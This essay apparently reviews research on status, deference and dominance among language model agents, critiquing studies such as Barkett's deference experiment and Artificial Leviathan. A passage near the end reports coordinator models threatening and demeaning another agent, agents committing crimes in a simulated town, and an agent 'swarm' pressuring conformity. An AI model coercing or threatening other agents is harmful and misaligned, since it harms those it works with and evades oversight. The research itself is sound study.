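Two agents with equal rights may still defer to each other unequally. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested this by adapting a 1972 experiment on American airmen, each of whom believed his partner had a different military rank. Two models separately rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Barkett then introduced them to each other, with or without a description of their status, showed each model both ratings and let it revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

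Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others matched GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The thesis describes its method as using 50 trials per condition, but its results come from about 500.

| Pair | Status given | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First is senior | 24% | 59% |
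| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First is senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Second is senior | 77% | 74% |

Labels clearly affected deference between copies of the same model. When Barkett made the stronger of two different models senior, its deference also fell, from 76 to 37 percent. Making the weaker model senior had almost no effect.

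Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, since GPT-3.5-turbo deferred far more often than a GPT-4.1-nano copy in the same position. I don't think the data support this. Without labels, the only clue to a partner's ability was a single number, and the two unequal models deferred equally often. If GPT-4.1-nano had detected that its partner was weaker, it should have deferred to it less than to its own copy. Instead, it deferred 76 percent of the time to GPT-3.5-turbo and 43 percent of the time to its copy.

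A simpler explanation is that two copies of the same model often give a review the same rating, and a model can't move towards a partner it already agrees with. Two different models would disagree more often and so have more chances to defer. That could also explain why the junior label had no effect on GPT-4.1-nano in the mixed pairs, if it was already moving towards its partner's rating in nearly every trial where the ratings differed. Recalculating the rates from only those trials would show whether this explanation is right.

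The labels that produced a large gap in deference were close to orders. In a pilot, Barkett gave the models credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, and the gap was only 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. The 35-point gap between copies appeared after Barkett rewrote the prompts to name a team leader and a trainee and to state whose judgment took precedence. The models were trained to follow instructions and may have been doing so here. The result is therefore stronger evidence about assigned command than about whether models grant prestige to an expert.

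Other studies disagree about how much authority matters. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents with higher status persuaded their partners more often. For the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate rose from 25.0 to 30.9 percent, while larger models, including GPT-5, showed a smaller effect. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a stated norm, from a casual remark by a few people to an executive's order. Average conformity across eight models stayed between 80 and 88 percent and did not rise steadily with authority, since it was already so high that authority had little room to increase it.

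Real differences in ability can also affect which agents become prominent, but roles can matter more. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that larger or more capable models generally became more prominent in networks of communicating agents. When prompts gave agents roles with different preferences about whom to interact with, agents in the favoured role stayed more prominent even if the others ran on a stronger model. This kind of prominence resembles leadership more than dominance.

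Barkett's experiment could not have produced a lasting relationship. Every trial used fresh copies with no shared past, and neither model gained or lost anything by deferring. Both could also defer at once, which left it unclear which model was dominant, and this must have happened in at least half of the unlabelled trials.

### Authority measured by proposals

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a group of 18 agents for longer, running their simulation, CAREB-MAS, for 30 rounds. Six agents belong to one family, six to another and six to none. In each round, the agents group themselves into communities, discuss what to produce, and propose a division of labour for themselves and up to three others. Each agent then decides for itself how to divide its time among three goods, and each community shares out what it made.

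In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the prompts name no leader and agents cannot punish each other. The study measures an agent's authority by how closely the others' final decisions match the proposals it made to them. In the main runs, which used DeepSeek-V3, the number of proposals an agent made was by far the best predictor of its authority. How elaborately it spoke, how much it had earned and how close it felt to others had no reliable independent effect.

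Part of that finding follows from how authority is measured. An agent that proposes nothing to others gets an authority of zero by definition, so any agent with a partly successful proposal scores higher. But the definition does not guarantee the whole relationship, because the published formula adds up the mismatches across an agent's proposals, and a second proposal as accurate as the first therefore lowers the score. A regression restricted to agents that made at least one proposal in a given round would show how much of the relationship remains.

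The measure also can't distinguish influence from prediction. The agents soon settled into specialised work that hardly changed from round to round. If agent A proposes that B keep growing the crop B has always grown, and B does, A gains authority even though its proposal didn't change what B did. To measure influence, an experimenter could withhold a random half of the proposals from their recipients and see whether those recipients acted differently.

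Even if A's authority did influence proposals, it would be closer to the leadership of a hen that takes the flock to water than to dominance. B can ignore A without penalty, and the simulation has no equivalent of a fight that B avoids by complying.

Ji and colleagues report that authority remained unequal throughout the simulation. The distribution of authority scores over time supports this, but it would look the same if different agents took turns at the top, so it does not show that the agents' ranking was stable.

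The role of family is uncertain too. In one analysis, agents with equal skills gained authority from close relationships mainly if they belonged to a family. In the comparison of three language models, the corresponding effect for DeepSeek-V3 was close to zero. Family ties more clearly affected whom the agents addressed. Only 6.9 percent of proposals went from one family to the other, whereas about 24 percent would have if every agent had picked others at random. The rules probably strengthened this separation, because agents deliberate only within communities, and communities form among agents with close relationships.

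### Robbery and permanent submission

An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a study of dominance because its agents fight. Its title refers to *Leviathan*, in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo each start with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent can farm, trade, give something away or try to rob another agent, which can resist or concede.

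If the victim resists, the probability that the robber wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the robber's strength minus the victim's. Strengths vary little under the standard settings, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A robber two standard deviations stronger than its victim therefore wins only 60 percent of the time. Luck should decide many fights, and the agents remember the last 30 events they took part in, so an unlucky start could persuade an agent that it is weak. This would work much like a loser effect, though through a written log.

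All four standard runs ended with every agent under one ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues show in detail, this took 21 days. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39.1 percent of all actions before a single ruler emerged to 3.7 percent after. Resisted robberies fell from 31.2 to 1.0 percent.

The rules made a single ruler almost inevitable once agents began to concede. Concession is permanent, and an agent that concedes brings all its subordinates with it. Each concession by an independent agent therefore reduces the number of independent agents by one, so nine agents have one ruler after eight concessions. The more informative result is that the agents conceded at all, although the prompts advised them to do so only if they were sure they would rarely win.

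The simulation's rules also produced some of the peace. Subordinates couldn't refuse a robbery by a superior, so resistance had to become rarer as more agents submitted. The fall in robberies is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because the ruler could have robbed its subordinates without risk. Still, the prompts described a desire for peace, and the bargain offered to a victim included protection. Hobbes's account is certainly in the training text of a model like this, so the agents may have been reproducing a familiar story.

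Agents with shorter memories took longer to submit, and those that remembered only one day took over 90 days on average. This fits the idea that an agent needs to remember its defeats before it will yield. The outcome also depended on a setting that limits how improbable the model's choices can be. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to the likelier half of its options, the agents only robbed and resisted.

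Like SovSim, *Artificial Leviathan* cannot test whether subordinates would revolt, although its ruler emerges from conflict. A subordinate that has grown rich, or noticed that its superior keeps losing fights, cannot take back its submission. The simulation could test for revolt if agents were allowed to withdraw a concession by fighting again. If the ruler then survived for long, the agents' expectations would be maintaining the hierarchy, whereas if it fell within days, the hierarchy had depended on the contract rule.

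### Favouring one's own group

Language model agents can also treat others unequally without ranking them. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 13 ways to split points between two others, and giving one recipient more always meant giving the other less. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents favoured the one from their own. This bias disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human.

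Group labels also affect whom models defer to. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when there were no groups, 16.7 percent when the seven belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. Even the meaningless labels "Blue" and "Green" had this effect. A Blue model conformed only 4.2 percent of the time when the majority was Green.

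When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from one member of the other group raised conformity to 21.4 percent. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed most of these group effects and halved conformity even without groups.

These biases could let groups of agents exclude outsiders by giving them fewer points and listening to them less, without the force that reinforcement learners used in the apple games. Neither experiment shows that this would happen, since the recipients in Wang and colleagues' study could not respond, and the models in Soffer and colleagues' study answered questions but had no resources to share. An excluded group that could retaliate might also do enough harm to make the other agents stop favouring their own group.

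### Newer models and agents in the wild

Results from one model may not apply to another. Fortune (2026) reported on a simulated town that its creators populated with different models. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Agents running on GPT-5-mini committed two, but their run ended after seven days because they neglected their own survival, so their low crime count was not evidence of a settled order.

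Some models pressure other agents even without formal authority over them. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes tests in which one model, presented in the prompt as a coordinator among peers, had to get another, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, to do office tasks. In 30 runs per model, the four models from companies other than Anthropic typically escalated to attacking the other agent's competence and threatening its existence, according to the models' own reports. This would count as dominance only if the other agent gave way because of the threats and kept doing so.

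*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) provides the most direct observation of changing ranks. It describes a "proto-hierarchy" among 9 to 25 agents that could follow one another, as on a social network. The order shifted as the agents moved from one theme to another, but sessions lasted only about an hour, too short to tell whether the same few agents kept returning to the top. The agents could also see a ranking, and the paper raises the question of whether the ranking and the follower system produced the hierarchy. Hiding the ranking from half the groups would be a simple way to test this.

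City St George's' *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* reports that small committed groups of language model agents could tip a whole population from an established name for something to a new one. A few stubborn subordinates might undo a dominance order in a similar way, but they would find it harder. Everyone in a naming game gains by agreeing, so the majority has little reason to hold out once enough others have switched, whereas a dominant agent loses its advantage by giving in.

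There is even less evidence from agents working outside the laboratory. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents reportedly called themselves "the swarm" and strongly pressured one another to conform. Their summary mentions social structure and collaboration but no ranking of individuals.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of lasting dominance on the flagship models released that autumn, though existing benchmarks test related behavior. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a game of Hawk-Dove with a prize of 4 and a fighting cost of 6, and records how often a model presses or concedes. Its players meet only once, so they can't form a lasting dominance relationship.

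A version of Chicken Coop for language models would be cheap to run. Six copies of a model would meet in random pairs under neutral names. They would be told the payoffs rather than a story about bosses, and each would keep a log of its own meetings. If an order formed, the experimenter could swap the logs of the top and bottom agents but not their names. If those two then followed their new logs while the other four kept responding to their names, the former leader would start yielding to rivals that still expected it not to. The experimenter could then see whether the group restored the old order or settled on another.
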